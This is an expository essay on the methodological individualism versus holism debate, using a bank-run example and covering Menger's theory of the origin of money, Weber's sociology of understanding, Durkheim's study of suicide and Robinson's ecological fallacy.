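# Methodological individualism and holism in social science, and what they imply for group agents

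## What individualists and holists disagree about

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that social scientists should explain social phenomena, such as wars, prices and crime rates, by what individual people do and think. Methodological holists hold that some explanations in terms of institutions, classes or whole societies are indispensable, or at least adequate without further explanation in terms of individuals. In *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel follows the sociologist Lars Udehn in saying that the debate was most intense around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. Several theses are called "individualism", and people often take an argument for one as an argument for another.

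An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a town bank has 1,000 depositors with 10,000 pounds each. It keeps 1 million of this 10 million pounds in cash, and the rest is in long-term loans. The town's mill closes, a rumour spreads that the bank's borrowers cannot repay, and one morning 130 depositors queue to withdraw all their savings. The hundredth empties the vault, and the bank closes for good. (This expands an example from the philosopher Julie Zahle's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) One explanation is that the bank failed because frightened people withdrew their savings. Another is that it failed because it held cash for only a tenth of its deposits when the local economy collapsed.

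### Four theses

| Thesis | Claim | For the failed bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ontological individualism | The social world consists of individuals and their relations, so that facts about them fix all social facts | Given everything the townspeople did, believed and owed one another, it could not have been otherwise that the bank had failed |
| Explanatory individualism | Facts about individuals can adequately explain every social phenomenon | The fears and choices of depositors, borrowers and managers are enough to explain the failure |
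| Methodological individualism | Social scientists should seek, and accept as final, only explanations in terms of individuals | An economist who stops at the low cash reserve has stopped too early |
| Conceptual individualism | One can define social terms using only terms that refer to individuals | Descriptions of people, free of social vocabulary, could replace "bank", "deposit" and "withdraw" |

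Philosophers often state ontological individualism in terms of supervenience, meaning that social facts cannot differ unless facts about individuals differ too. Ontological holists, who believe that social phenomena exist over and above individuals, are now rare. According to Zahle and Collin (2014), in *Rethinking the Individualism-Holism Debate*, most participants in the debate consider themselves ontological individualists, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about explanation.

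Usage in the literature is looser than in the table. Brian Epstein, in a chapter of Zahle and Collin's volume, uses "methodological" and "explanatory" individualism as two names for one thesis. Joseph Heath, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, uses "methodological individualism" for a stricter rule that he credits to the sociologist Max Weber. Under this rule, social scientists must explain social phenomena as results of individual actions, and explain those actions by the beliefs, desires and other intentional states that motivate them. If the run on the bank spread through an involuntary panic that no depositor could have put into words, an account of that panic would be about individuals but would not satisfy Weber's rule.

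### From what society consists of to how to explain it

The most tempting inference among the four is from the ontological thesis, that society consists of individuals, to the explanatory or methodological one, that individuals must explain it. Van Bouwel calls this the ontological fallacy. One of his examples is J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, who in 1952 started from the truism that people create all social phenomena and inferred that a social scientist can keep searching for explanations until he reaches psychological terms. In a second article that year, Watkins withdrew the claim that the truism entails the methodological principle and claimed only that the truism supports it. Pierre Demeulenaere made the same kind of inference in 2011, in his introduction to a volume on analytical sociology. He argued that because social life exists only by virtue of the actors who live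 it, sociologists must explain every social fact by direct reference to what those actors do.

But fixing a fact is different from explaining it. What people hold, owe and have promised at three o'clock makes it true then that the bank cannot pay. An explanation of the failure cites earlier causes, and it has to answer the question someone is asking. Suppose the question is why this bank failed when the one across the river survived. A full account of the fears of each of the 130 depositors in the queue may not answer this, because any other 130 depositors would also have emptied the vault, whereas a larger reserve would have saved the bank.

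An individualist can reply that the reserve was low because the managers chose to lend so much, which is also a fact about individuals. That may be true, and the example doesn't refute explanatory individualism. But it does show that the thesis needs an argument beyond the remark that banks consist of people. Epstein makes the same point about "global" supervenience, which concerns the whole distribution of social and individual facts at once. It can hold even if nobody could identify which individual facts determine which social ones, and it implies nothing about how to explain a social phenomenon. *Methodological individualism today* (2012) likewise notes that the ontological thesis is compatible with satisfactory causal explanations of some social factors by others.

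Some individualists try to fill the gap with a premise about causes. Watkins thought it a metaphysical commonplace that people are the only moving agents in history, so that social wholes cannot affect anyone. The encyclopedia article *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science* replies: "to cause individuals to cause is still to cause." The slump was a cause of the bank's failure even though it worked through the depositors' fears. Another worry is that the inference from composition proves too much. Depositors consist of cells and cells of molecules, so the same reasoning would require us to explain the bank run through biology and then through chemistry. Zahle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports this regress as a standard holist argument and points out that it is purely negative, since it gives no guidance about when a holist explanation is the right one.

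Van Bouwel accepts that ontology is relevant to method. He objects to conclusions drawn in advance, for all the social sciences at once, without studying how any of them work. It would be fair to object on ontological grounds to a theory in which a bank's cash ran out although nobody withdrew, lent, spent or stole any of it. But individualists who want their rule to hold everywhere need other arguments. In *Why be a methodological individualist?*, Zahle and Kincaid (2019) examined four kinds, based on causation, explanatory depth, agency and normativity, and found none convincing. They concluded that individualist explanations may sometimes be better, but that nothing shows they always are.

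Even if explanatory individualism were true, the methodological rule would not follow. Heath, citing a remark of Udehn's, notes that the fact that one can explain a phenomenon through individuals does not imply that one should, especially when less detailed knowledge is enough for the purpose. For example, a supervisor deciding which of forty banks to inspect first might reasonably rank them by cash reserve alone.

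The rule can also be useful where the explanatory thesis is in doubt. Heath says social scientists adopted it mainly because it guards against assuming that what is in a group's interest is in each member's interest. Bank depositors as a group do best if nobody withdraws, but once a run looks likely, each does best by withdrawing early. An economist who reasoned only from "the depositors' interest" would predict that they leave their money in the bank. This is a good reason to look for what individuals want and expect, but it gives much weaker support to the other half of the rule, the refusal to accept any other kind of explanation as final.

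Conceptual individualism has fared worst of the four, but its failure leaves other individualist claims open. In 1955 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued that defining "bank teller" requires the term "bank", and that defining "bank" requires terms such as "legal tender" and "contract", which bring in further social terms. Even if he was right, a bank could still consist only of people, because a word may resist definition in terms of individuals whatever the thing it names consists of. Explanatory individualism could survive as well. To replace a theory about banks with one about individuals, a theorist needs only a lawlike link between terms that pick out the same things, and those terms need not have the same meaning. Zahle's entry adds that few holists have followed Mandelbaum in arguing that holist explanations are needed because social terms can't be translated into individualist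 ones. The opposite inference is stronger. If every social term had an individualist definition, anyone could rewrite a holist explanation as an individualist one, though the result might be too long to enlighten anybody.

### Politics, atomism and psychologism

Political individualism is a view about how free people should be and what the state owes them. Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who coined the phrase "methodological individualism" in 1908, insisted that methodological and political individualism have nothing in common, and Weber thought it "a tremendous misunderstanding" to read a system of values into an individualist method. Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek, however, thought that methodological holism supported totalitarian politics. Historically, people's methods and politics have not always matched in this way. *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science*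 cites Thomas Hobbes, who was in effect a methodological individualist but advocated something close to absolute government. Similarly, an economist can trace the bank's failure entirely to depositors' choices and still conclude that the state should insure every deposit.

Atomism is the view that one can fully describe individuals without mentioning their social relations. Hobbes asks his readers to consider men as if they had just sprung up out of the earth like mushrooms, without any engagement to each other. Depositors in a bank run do have social ties, since each has a claim on a bank and fears what the others are about to do. An atomist has to start from people who lack such ties and deduce the run from what happens when they meet. Weber's individualism, as Heath describes it, does not require this, because it allows that human psychology may be thoroughly social. *Atomism versus holism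 in social ontology* (2023) quotes a more fundamental version of the issue, which is whether a person could form concepts and think with them without depending on the responses of other people. Someone who answers no rejects atomism but can still explain every bank run by the thoughts of depositors.

Psychologism, the view that social laws reduce to laws of human psychology, is harder to separate from methodological individualism. In the bank example, the situation explains most of the queue. The bank pays in order of arrival and has cash for a hundred, so even a calm depositor who understands this and expects others to withdraw has good reason to hurry. A believer in psychologism would instead look for some law of panic. Popper rejected psychologism while recommending methodological individualism. Heath finds that Popper's formulation nevertheless looks equivalent to at least some form of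 psychological reduction, and Watkins's talk of "psychological terms" did not make the distinction clearer. Many readers wondered how anyone could hold one doctrine without the other.

### Two debates about explanation

Zahle's entry divides the quarrel over explanation into two debates. Both depend on a distinction between kinds of explanation, and she reports more than one way of drawing it. On the most common, a holist explanation is one that does its explaining in terms of social phenomena, and an individualist explanation does it in terms of individuals, their actions, beliefs and the like. What they explain makes no difference. "Many depositors withdrew their money, so the bank ran out of cash" is therefore an individualist explanation of something social. (Some writers require both halves to be of the same kind, and then the sentence belongs to neither class.)

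The older debate is about dispensability: should social scientists do without holist explanations? Zahle distinguishes three positions.

- Strong holists would offer only holist explanations and drop individualist ones.
- Moderate holists think that some cases call for holist explanations and others for individualist ones, so that social science needs both.
- Individualists would offer only individualist explanations and drop holist ones.

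Strong holism has few defenders, if any, so the debate is between moderate holists and individualists. Both accept the explanation based on frightened depositors, but they disagree about whether the explanation based on the low reserve and the slump must eventually be replaced. Individualists sometimes restrict their claim to final explanations, which allows them to accept "the reserve was too low" as a stopgap until somebody works out who decided what.

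The debate about microfoundations, which became prominent around 1980, is narrower. It concerns purely holist explanations, in which both the cause and the effect are social, such as "the slump brought down the bank". Microfoundations are an account, usually in three parts, of how individuals' actions produce a relation between large-scale social variables. In this example, the slump gave depositors reason to doubt the bank, their doubts led them to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals together exhausted the bank's cash. Individualists in this debate insist that every purely holist explanation needs microfoundations, but they disagree about whether an explanation without them is merely less satisfying, incomplete, or not an explanation at all. Holists think that some purely holist explanations are adequate without them.

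This individualism is much weaker than the kind that would eliminate holist explanations. Its three-part account starts with the slump affecting people's beliefs, which is itself a holist explanation by the common definition. An economist can consistently side with the moderate holists on whether holist explanations are dispensable and with the individualists on whether they need microfoundations.

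### Norms, roles and the manager's order

Individualists and holists disagree partly because they classify the same explanations differently. Suppose a bank teller closed the counter because the manager, seeing the queue, told the teller to, and tellers are supposed to do what managers tell them. Holists usually count norms and social roles as social phenomena, along with organisations, revolutions and literacy rates, because nobody can be a teller without a bank. Many individualists say that a norm expresses people's beliefs about how they should act and that a role is a property of the person who has it. Each side can therefore claim the explanation as its own, and, as Zahle observes, they end up talking past one another.

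The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass argues that a manager's power to dismiss someone really belongs to the firm, which exercises it through her, so an explanation that cites the dismissal is in fact a holist one. From this and similar cases, he concludes that social science needs holist explanations. Zahle replies, in her chapter of the 2014 volume, that individualists have no reason to accept the premise, because they generally count hiring, firing and voting as things individuals do. The more narrowly individualist explanations are defined, the easier it is to show that they are insufficient. She would like both sides to give pragmatic reasons for where they draw the line between individualist and holist explanations, which they rarely do. In *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism-Holism Debate* (2019), she adds that the explanations individualists widely accept span several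 levels, so it is a mistake to describe the whole dispute as one between an individual level and a social level.

We learn little from calling a view individualist if the classification is too generous. Udehn, whom Van Bouwel quotes, can conceive of a methodological individualism that assigns nearly all explanatory power to institutions and only a small fraction to individuals. Suppose, too, that banks with small reserves fail more often in slumps. This is a regularity about organisations and economies, and it doesn't mention any manager or teller. Even if individualists and holists agreed about roles, they would still disagree about whether an explanation may stop there.

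People also explain events by what the bank itself wanted. Someone might say, for example, that the bank capped withdrawals at 200 pounds at noon because it hoped to stay open until Friday. Zahle's entry classes such explanations as intentional because they account for a group's action by the group's own reasons. Weber accepted this way of talking in everyday life, but in sociology he counted only individual persons as agents. Van Bouwel separates the question of whether social entities can be agents from whether individuals can explain every social phenomenon. Even if what the directors and clerks thought and did fixes every fact about the cap and explains it, we still don't know whose hope it was to stay open until Friday. One director may have voted for the cap to please the regulator, and another because he wanted to go home. It therefore remains open whether a court, a firm or any other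 organised collective can have aims if only individuals act.

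## Menger, Schumpeter and Weber start from individual action (1871–1922)

The best-known statement of the claim that only individuals act is in Weber's sociology, but the method it supports is older. Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, used it in his *Principles of Economics* (1871) to try to trace complex economic phenomena back to the actions of individuals. He defended it in 1883, in a quarrel with German economists that historians call the *Methodenstreit*, or dispute over methods.

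### The dispute over method

Menger's opponents belonged to the historical school, which then prevailed in Germany. They collected facts about particular peoples and periods and explained economic phenomena by their place in a historical development. Menger made the case for theory in *Investigations into the Method of the Social Sciences* (1883). Gustav Schmoller, the school's leader, sharply criticized the book that same year, and Menger replied in 1884 with sixteen letters on "the errors of historicism".

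Menger and Schmoller disagreed about what an economy is. In a textbook of 1900, Schmoller described political economy as a "real whole" whose parts act on one another and which has effects of its own. He saw a national economy as a system of habits and arrangements dominated by the spirit of a people. The sociologist Nathalie Bulle (2024), in *Methodological Individualism: Introduction and Founding Texts*, adds that he thought people of the same race and place share qualities of body and mind, which they partly inherit. Bulle is a committed individualist, and the textbook came out seventeen years after the quarrel began, so these may be Schmoller's least defensible views. They still show why individualists objected to explanations in which a people's spirit determines what its members do, with no account of how it does so.

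Menger held that prices, wages and interest rates were mostly the unintended results of countless people pursuing their own interests. He distinguished two kinds of theoretical research. "Empirical-realistic" research describes regularities in phenomena as we find them. "Exact" research isolates the simplest and most typical elements of a phenomenon, which in social science are individuals and their aspirations, and works out the laws by which complex phenomena develop from them. An exact theorist of grain prices ignores the farmer's religion and the miller's politics, and so understands only the economic side of the market. Menger thought that both kinds were legitimate and that the deepest understanding required both.

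Schmoller treated the quarrel as one between induction and deduction, an opposition he claimed to have already overcome. He also accused Menger of "Manchesterism", the doctrine that free markets serve the common good best. Menger replied that this had no more to do with exact economic theory than a gunpowder plot has with theoretical chemistry.

A more serious objection came from writers who compared societies to organisms. They argued that if a society is an indivisible whole, anyone who analyses it into individuals must misrepresent it. Menger pointed out that physiologists explain organisms by physical and chemical processes without denying that an organism is a unit. They want to know how the unit came about and how it works, and anyone who takes the comparison seriously should want to know the same about societies. This is a good answer to the charge that analysis denies the whole, but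 it doesn't show that the analysis will succeed. Menger admitted that with living organisms it might never succeed completely.

### How money could arise without a designer

When people agreed on an institution or a legislature created it, Menger thought we should explain it by what its creators were trying to do. But language, law, markets and money already existed in periods when nobody could have planned them. Many of his contemporaries called their growth "organic", which he thought explained nothing. He wanted to know how institutions that serve the common good can arise "without a common will to create them", a question Hayek took up in the 1940s.

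Menger's most fully developed answer is about money. He outlined it in 1871 and 1883 and gave the fullest version in 1892 in *On the Origins of Money*, where he asked why everyone is ready to exchange useful goods for little metal discs that seem to have no use. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had attributed this to agreement or law. Menger objected that such an important decision, taken in many different places, would have left some trace in the historical record, and he knew of none. In his own account, each person considers only his own interest.

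The account begins with barter, in which people accept only goods they need. Suppose A wants what B has, B wants what C has, and C wants what A has. All three would gain from a three-way exchange, but no two of them can strike a bargain, so they usually don't trade. Many trades also fail because one party's good is indivisible, or because people want things at different times.

However, goods differ in what Menger called saleableness, which is how easily an owner can sell them at any convenient time at a price that matches the general economic situation. Someone who has to sell corn or cotton at once in an organised market loses at most a few pence on the total. A seller of large quantities of cloth has to accept a considerable reduction, and the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts does much worse. A good is more saleable if many people with the means to pay want more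 of it than they have, and if it is easy to divide. It is also more saleable if it is cheap to transport, because it can be sold over a wider area, and if it is durable, because its owner can wait longer to sell.

If a man brings astronomical instruments to market and finds nobody who both wants one and has the grain he needs, he does well to accept cattle instead. He may have no use for cattle, but more people want them than want his instruments, so he is more likely to find someone who will trade grain for them. This holds whether or not anyone else treats cattle as a medium of exchange, which answers the objection that nobody would accept money before other people did.

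At first only the shrewdest traders see the advantage of accepting the most saleable goods in order to trade them again. Others notice that these traders do well and copy them, and the practice becomes habitual until everyone follows it. General acceptance makes these goods far more saleable than before, which gives people with other goods a stronger reason to exchange them for these first. The difference in saleability between cattle and cloth, once a matter of degree, becomes for practical purposes a difference between money and wares.

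Gold and silver eventually displaced other goods as money because almost everyone wanted them and few had enough, and because they are durable, divisible and cheap to transport relative to their value. States later minted coins, guaranteed their weight and fineness, and fixed legal standards. Menger thought this perfected money but did not create it. He accepted, though, that a legislature can introduce money from scratch, as might happen in a new colony.

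The argument shows that an institution can serve everyone even if nobody set it up for that purpose. It is weaker as history, because Menger lists goods that have been used as money, among them cattle, skins, salt and cowrie shells, but doesn't follow any particular people through the stages he describes. If the lack of records counts against an ancient agreement to adopt money, it also counts against his own account, though less so, because a gradual change in habits would leave fewer records.

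Menger thought many other institutions had grown up in a similar way. A farmer settles on empty land, an artisan, an innkeeper and a grocer follow because they can make a living there, and eventually there is a town that nobody set out to found. But he said the law, the state and the monetary system of his own day came from both unplanned growth and deliberate legislation.

### Schumpeter names the method

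Schumpeter named the method "methodological individualism" in a chapter of his first book, published in German in 1908. According to *A Century of Methodological Individualism Part 1* (Denis, 2010), the phrase first appeared in English a year later, in Schumpeter's article for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Critics were attacking economic theory as "atomism", and Schumpeter believed that much of their hostility was directed at free-market politics, so he distinguished the method from political individualism. The method requires only that descriptions of certain economic processes start from the actions of individuals. A socialist could therefore consistently use it, and a defender of free markets could consistently start from society as a whole.

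In the 1909 article, Schumpeter argued from how economists explain prices. They begin with marginal utility, the value a person places on a little more of a good, which depends on what the person wants and already owns. Society has no brain or nerves, so it can't want anything, and the theorist has to begin with individuals. Schumpeter knew that fashion and the opportunity to trade change what people want, but he took the resulting wants as given and left their causes to sociology.

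In the 1908 chapter, Schumpeter recommended starting from individuals because it led quickly to useful results in pure economic theory. This is far weaker than a rule for all social scientists. He thought the approach would not get anyone very far in sociology or in the study of organisations, and he fully accepted that social influences determine what individuals do. An ethnologist, he said, doesn't care about any one person's hair, but can find out a population's typical hair colour only by looking at individuals.

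Denis nevertheless classes Schumpeter as a reductionist, someone who understands a whole as an aggregate of parts taken in isolation. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson had read Schumpeter as merely marking off pure economics from other approaches. Denis agrees only in part. He reads Schumpeter as allowing other disciplines to ask where people's preferences come from, but not as endorsing any other method for understanding social phenomena. The 1908 chapter fits Hodgson's reading better, because in it Schumpeter expressly rejects the view that social phenomena are merely the sum of individual ones and allows that even pure theory may some day have to give up its individualist starting point. Schumpeter's interests later shifted, and *Schumpeter's Split Between "Pure" Economics and Institutional Economics* (Bögenhold 2018) compares his early position with his later work.

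### Weber on action and understanding

Weber valued individualism for more than its convenience. He credited Menger with first noticing that social scientists have an advantage over physicists, because they can find out what the people they study are trying to do, while physicists have no such access to atoms. Weber based his conception of sociology on this advantage in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death.

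Weber defined sociology as a science that tries to understand social action by interpreting it, and thereby to explain its course and effects. Behaviour counts as action if the person attaches a subjective meaning to it, and as social action if that meaning refers to the behaviour of others. A depositor who joins a queue at the bank because he expects others to withdraw their savings is engaged in social action, but if he trips on the steps, that is mere behaviour. Weber thought the boundary between action and mere behaviour was fluid, because much of what people do from habit lies between the two.

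We understand an action when we grasp what the person meant by it. We can see that a man is chopping wood, but to explain why, we have to know whether he is earning a wage, getting fuel for his house or working off his anger. A biologist can discover rules for how cells behave but can't understand their behaviour in this way. If sociologists described people only by such rules, they would give up knowledge that no natural scientist can have. Weber admitted, however, that interpretations are more hypothetical and fragmentary than the results of observation.

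Weber then applied the same test to collectives. He held that only individuals act with intentions that we can understand in this way, so for sociology there is no collective personality that acts. When sociologists speak of a state, a corporation or a family, they mean a certain course of action that individuals take or might take. Lawyers can still treat a company as a person with rights and duties, because they have a different purpose.

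Weber did little to defend the premises of this argument. He introduced the aim of understanding as what he meant by "sociology", and said that nobody should have this kind of sociology imposed on them. A researcher who looks for regularities in bank failures is therefore doing something different, but not necessarily worse. Weber also didn't argue at length that only individuals have intentions of the relevant kind. Someone who believes that a board of directors can form an intention of its own would reject that premise.

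Weber also conceded that the ideas judges, officials and ordinary citizens have about what the state is and what it may demand have a powerful and often dominant influence on what they do. The modern state exists largely because some people act on the belief that it exists, or that it ought to. In the same way, a teller hands over cash because she believes that the bank owes it to the depositor. A sociologist who reports her belief needs the word "bank", even if no bank ever acts. Weber's individualism therefore doesn't depend on replacing social terms with definitions that mention only individuals.

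Weber also allowed that research may have to begin with the whole. To study the officials of a socialist economy, for example, a sociologist first has to know which of their activities matter for keeping it going. But he considered this only preparation for the decisive work of finding out what motives lead officials and members to behave so that the community came into being and continues to exist.

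Weber was blunter in a letter of 9 March 1920 to the economist Robert Liefmann. He wrote that he had become a sociologist largely to end the use of collective concepts, and that sociology must start from the actions of one, a few or many individuals. Taken literally, this goes further than *Economy and Society*, where he found several legitimate uses for such concepts. Udehn, whom Van Bouwel quotes, thinks that Weber's individualism was a principle about how to define collective concepts, and that Popper and his followers turned it into one about explanation. The letter fits this reading, but Weber's definition of sociology already mentions causal explanation, and his question about the officials is about causes.

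### Ideal types

An interpretation of someone's action can make perfect sense and still be wrong. People hide their motives from themselves, do the same thing for different reasons, and often have conflicting motives. Weber therefore treated even the most convincing interpretation as a hypothesis about causes, to be compared with what people did.

Weber made the comparison with ideal types, which are deliberately pure models of some kind of action or institution. One such model might describe what people would do if they pursued a single economic aim without error or emotion. To explain a stock market panic, Weber would work out how investors would have acted without irrational impulses, then attribute their departures from that course to fear and other disturbances. Like a physicist's calculation for a perfect vacuum, the model never matches reality exactly, and using it doesn't commit anyone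 to the belief that people are mostly rational.

One of Weber's examples is Gresham's law, under which coins worth more as metal than their official value disappear from circulation. We can easily see why a sensible person would spend the worse coin and keep the better one. But Weber said the law would be worthless for understanding what people actually do if nobody could show that they behave at least roughly like this. Conversely, he would not count a statistical regularity as a sociological rule if nobody could grasp its meaning, though it might still be an important fact.

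Bulle notes that Weber challenged the part of Menger's programme that sought exact laws. In Weber's terms, Menger's account of money is best taken as an ideal type. It describes how money would arise among people who steadily pursue their own economic interests, and leaves open how closely any real currency followed that path.

### Atoms and individuals

Menger used the words "exact" and "atomistic" interchangeably, and Udehn describes his programme as atomism. Denis, who equates atomism with reductionism, agrees and says the same of Schumpeter. Bulle disagrees, because Menger never assumed that individuals are independent of the wholes they belong to. In a footnote, Menger called it foolish to interpret society in the "atomistic" way proper to the natural sciences. He wrote that we can't even picture atoms, whereas we know individuals and their aspirations from experience. Weber called the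 individual the "atom" of sociology but admitted that the analogy was questionable.

Menger's theory of money is not atomist, because it can't describe traders without their social relations. A trader accepts cattle because many other people want them, and he learns to do so by watching his neighbours.

Menger comes closer to atomism when he writes about origins. He thought the earliest states grew up among heads of families who lived side by side without political ties and gradually recognised their individual interests. He also claimed that every social phenomenon, at least in its original form, must have developed from individual factors. His account of money doesn't support this claim, because its traders already have a market, property and customs when it begins. Weber's argument doesn't need any such claim about origins, and his individuals carry ideas about the state and other institutions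 into almost everything they do. He is therefore easier to defend against the charge of atomism, although the difference lies more in what Menger said about the beginnings of society than in how he explained money.

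## Durkheim explains social facts by social facts (1895 onwards)

In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim laid down the rule that sociologists should look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not in the states of individual minds. This is nearly the reverse of Weber's rule. Durkheim wanted sociology to have a subject of its own that psychologists couldn't take over.

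### What counts as a social fact

Durkheim defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside the individual and can constrain him. A Frenchman did not invent his legal duties as a husband, his currency or his language, and they would continue without him. If he breaks the law, officials punish him. If he dresses oddly, people laugh and keep their distance. Nobody forbids an industrialist to use the methods of the previous century, but he will ruin himself if he does. Most people rarely notice the pressure because they conform willingly.

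Critics objected that on this definition a mountain would be a social fact, because it also forces people to adapt. Durkheim replied in the preface to the second edition that social constraint comes from the prestige of certain ideas and not from the rigidity of matter. He added that he had only meant to give outward signs by which sociologists could recognise social facts, and that he wasn't using constraint to explain anything.

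Durkheim thought that a social fact is widespread because the group imposes it, and not the other way round. A practice doesn't count as a social fact just because everyone does it. Everyone eats and sleeps, and that gives sociologists nothing to study. Social facts include fixed arrangements, such as the layout of roads, and passing "currents", such as the anger that sweeps through a crowd. Some currents are hard to observe directly, but he believed statistics could isolate them. Dividing the number of suicides in a year by the population cancels out the particular circumstances of each case, and the resulting rate expresses "a certain state of the collective mind".

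### The argument for the rule

Durkheim's main argument is that social facts constrain the individual from outside, so they can't have come from the individual's mind. Nothing that happens within the individual can therefore explain them, and "once the individual is ruled out, only society remains".

Durkheim expected the objection that a society contains only individuals. He agreed that it does, but replied that things often acquire new properties when they combine. Bronze is hard, though the copper, tin and lead in it are soft. Water is a liquid, though the hydrogen and oxygen in it are gases. A living cell contains only chemical particles, none of which is alive. He argued that people who associate also form something new, and that the group "thinks, feels and acts entirely differently" from how its members would in isolation. He concluded that any direct explanation of a social phenomenon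 by a psychological one is false.

Durkheim also argued that human nature cannot explain why institutions differ between societies, because it is much the same everywhere. Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer, the best-known sociologists before him, had traced social development to human nature, for example to a drive for self-improvement or for happiness. Durkheim noted too that similar institutions appear among very different peoples. City-states existed among the Phoenicians, Greeks and Romans, and were emerging among the Kabyles of Algeria. The feelings that writers cited as causes of the family, such as filial piety, also vary between societies, so he thought they were more likely to be its effects.

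Durkheim's argument from constraint rules out explaining a social fact by any one individual, but he wrote as if it ruled out explaining it by all individuals together. French exists outside any one speaker but not outside all speakers together. Durkheim himself described social pressure as the pressure that all exert on each. A man laughed at for his odd clothes can't explain the laughter by looking into his own mind, but he might explain it very well by what is in the minds of the people laughing.

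The comparison with bronze has a similar weakness. Metallurgists explain its hardness by the atoms in it and how they are arranged, which is roughly what Menger had said about physiologists and organisms. The example counts against atomism, but not against an individualist who takes people together with their relations. (Whether a whole has causal powers beyond those of its related parts is a question that later writers discussed under the name of emergence.)

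The argument from variation is the best of these, because something that is the same in every society can't explain why societies differ. It is effective against Comte, Spencer and psychologism generally. But people's beliefs and circumstances do vary, so they can help explain these differences. Menger's traders all want to exchange their goods on better terms, and they end up using cattle as money in one place and salt in another because different goods are easy to sell in each place.

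Durkheim also allowed an exception in a footnote to the chapter on explanation, reproduced in the excerpt *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*. He admitted that statesmen and men of genius can use their social authority to serve their own ideas and so affect how a society is constituted. He dismissed such cases as accidents that don't alter the basic features of a type of society. His rule therefore concerns lasting types of institution, and individuals can still explain a good deal of history.

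### *Suicide* as a test

In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim applied his method to an act that seems very private. Using official statistics from many European countries and regions, he observed that each society has its own suicide rate, which changes little from year to year. He argued that mental illness, heredity, climate and imitation could not account for the differences between societies.

Religion seemed to matter a great deal. Durkheim reported an average of 190 suicides a year per million inhabitants in Protestant states, 96 in states with mixed populations and 58 in Catholic ones. These states differed in many other ways, so he also made comparisons within countries. In Switzerland he could hold language roughly constant. French-speaking cantons had 83 suicides per million if they were Catholic and 453 if they were Protestant, while the figures for German-speaking cantons were 87 if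 Catholic and 293 if Protestant.

Durkheim attributed the difference to the kind of community each church formed, not to the prohibition of suicide, since both churches condemned it. Catholics shared more beliefs and practices, whereas Protestants left more to individual judgment and so had weaker ties to one another. He called suicide that results from weak ties to a group *egoistic*, and also found it among people without close family. *Altruistic* suicide occurs when a group absorbs its members so completely that they place little value on their own lives, as he thought happened among soldiers. *Anomic* suicide occurs when society stops limiting what people want. He used this to explain why suicides rose in sudden booms as well as in financial crashes, a pattern that is hard to attribute to poverty.

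The part of Durkheim's theory of suicide that concerns the family has held up fairly well. In *Durkheim's Theory of Suicide as Applied to the Family*, Danigelis and Pope re-analysed some of his data together with later figures from France and thirteen other countries. They found strong support for the theory, with significant exceptions. But they also found that sex, which Durkheim had treated in an ad hoc way, mattered even more than marital and family status.

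*Suicide* is not a very demanding test of the rule, however. Durkheim would expect loosely connected communities to have more suicides, but so would an individualist who believes that isolated people are more likely to despair. To support the rule over the individualist explanation, Durkheim needed evidence that the community makes a difference beyond the isolation of the particular people who die, and rates for whole regions can't provide it.

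### The ecological fallacy

Regional rates may not even show which people are at risk. The sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 American census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was positive, at 0.118 (on a scale from −1 to 1). But when Robinson correlated the percentage of foreign-born people in each state with the percentage of illiterate people, he got −0.526. Across the country's nine large divisions, he got −0.619.

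States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. This was probably because immigrants tended to settle where most of the native-born could read. Anyone who knew only the state percentages would have got the sign of the correlation among individuals wrong. In another of Robinson's examples, the grouped data give the right sign but a correlation that is far too large. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions.

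The reason is that two percentages for a state don't determine how the two groups overlap. If 10% of a state's people are immigrants and 5% are illiterate, every illiterate person might be an immigrant, or none might be. Robinson gave an equation for the general relationship, which we can rearrange as

r = ab·R + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)·w

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, R is the correlation across areas and w is the average correlation among individuals within an area. a and b measure how strongly each property clusters by area, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If both are 0.2, then ab is 0.04, and even a perfect correlation across areas adds only 0.04 to the correlation across individuals. The rest depends on the correlation within areas, which cannot be inferred from R.

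This mistake, inferring facts about individuals from correlations between groups, is called the ecological fallacy. In principle, the Catholic minority in a Protestant canton could account for the canton's high suicide rate. In *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, Andrew Gelman (2011) quotes two psychometricians who credit the label to Hanan Selvin in 1958 and trace the idea to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike. Selvin's paper was about *Suicide*.

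Whether Durkheim committed the ecological fallacy depends on what he was claiming. Van Tubergen, te Grotenhuis and Ultee describe the disagreement in their Dutch article *De invloed van religie en godsdienstige samenstelling van gemeenten op de kans*. Some critics think he made claims about groups, and others think he made claims about individuals but failed to test them with data on individuals. Robinson assumed that anyone who correlates areas wants to know about people. Durkheim often wanted to know about the areas themselves, and the fallacy does not affect those claims. He would still have to rule out other differences between Protestant and Catholic regions, and his account of why weak ties lead to suicide seems to imply something about which individuals are at risk.

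### Re-tests with data on individuals

For a few years, Dutch officials recorded the religion of each person who died along with the cause of death. Van Poppel and Day (1996), in *A Test of Durkheim's Theory of Suicide*, used these records for 1905 to 1910. After adjusting for age, they found that the recorded suicide rate among Catholics was 47% of the Protestant rate for men and 35% for women. So the difference Durkheim had found between regions also existed between individuals, at least in the recorded causes of death.

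But Catholics had higher rates of "sudden death" and of death from unspecified causes. A Catholic family had a strong reason to hide a suicide, because the church might refuse burial in consecrated ground, and a sympathetic doctor might choose not to investigate closely. Van Poppel and Day concluded that recording practices could explain the entire difference. They also doubted sociological theories of suicide in general.

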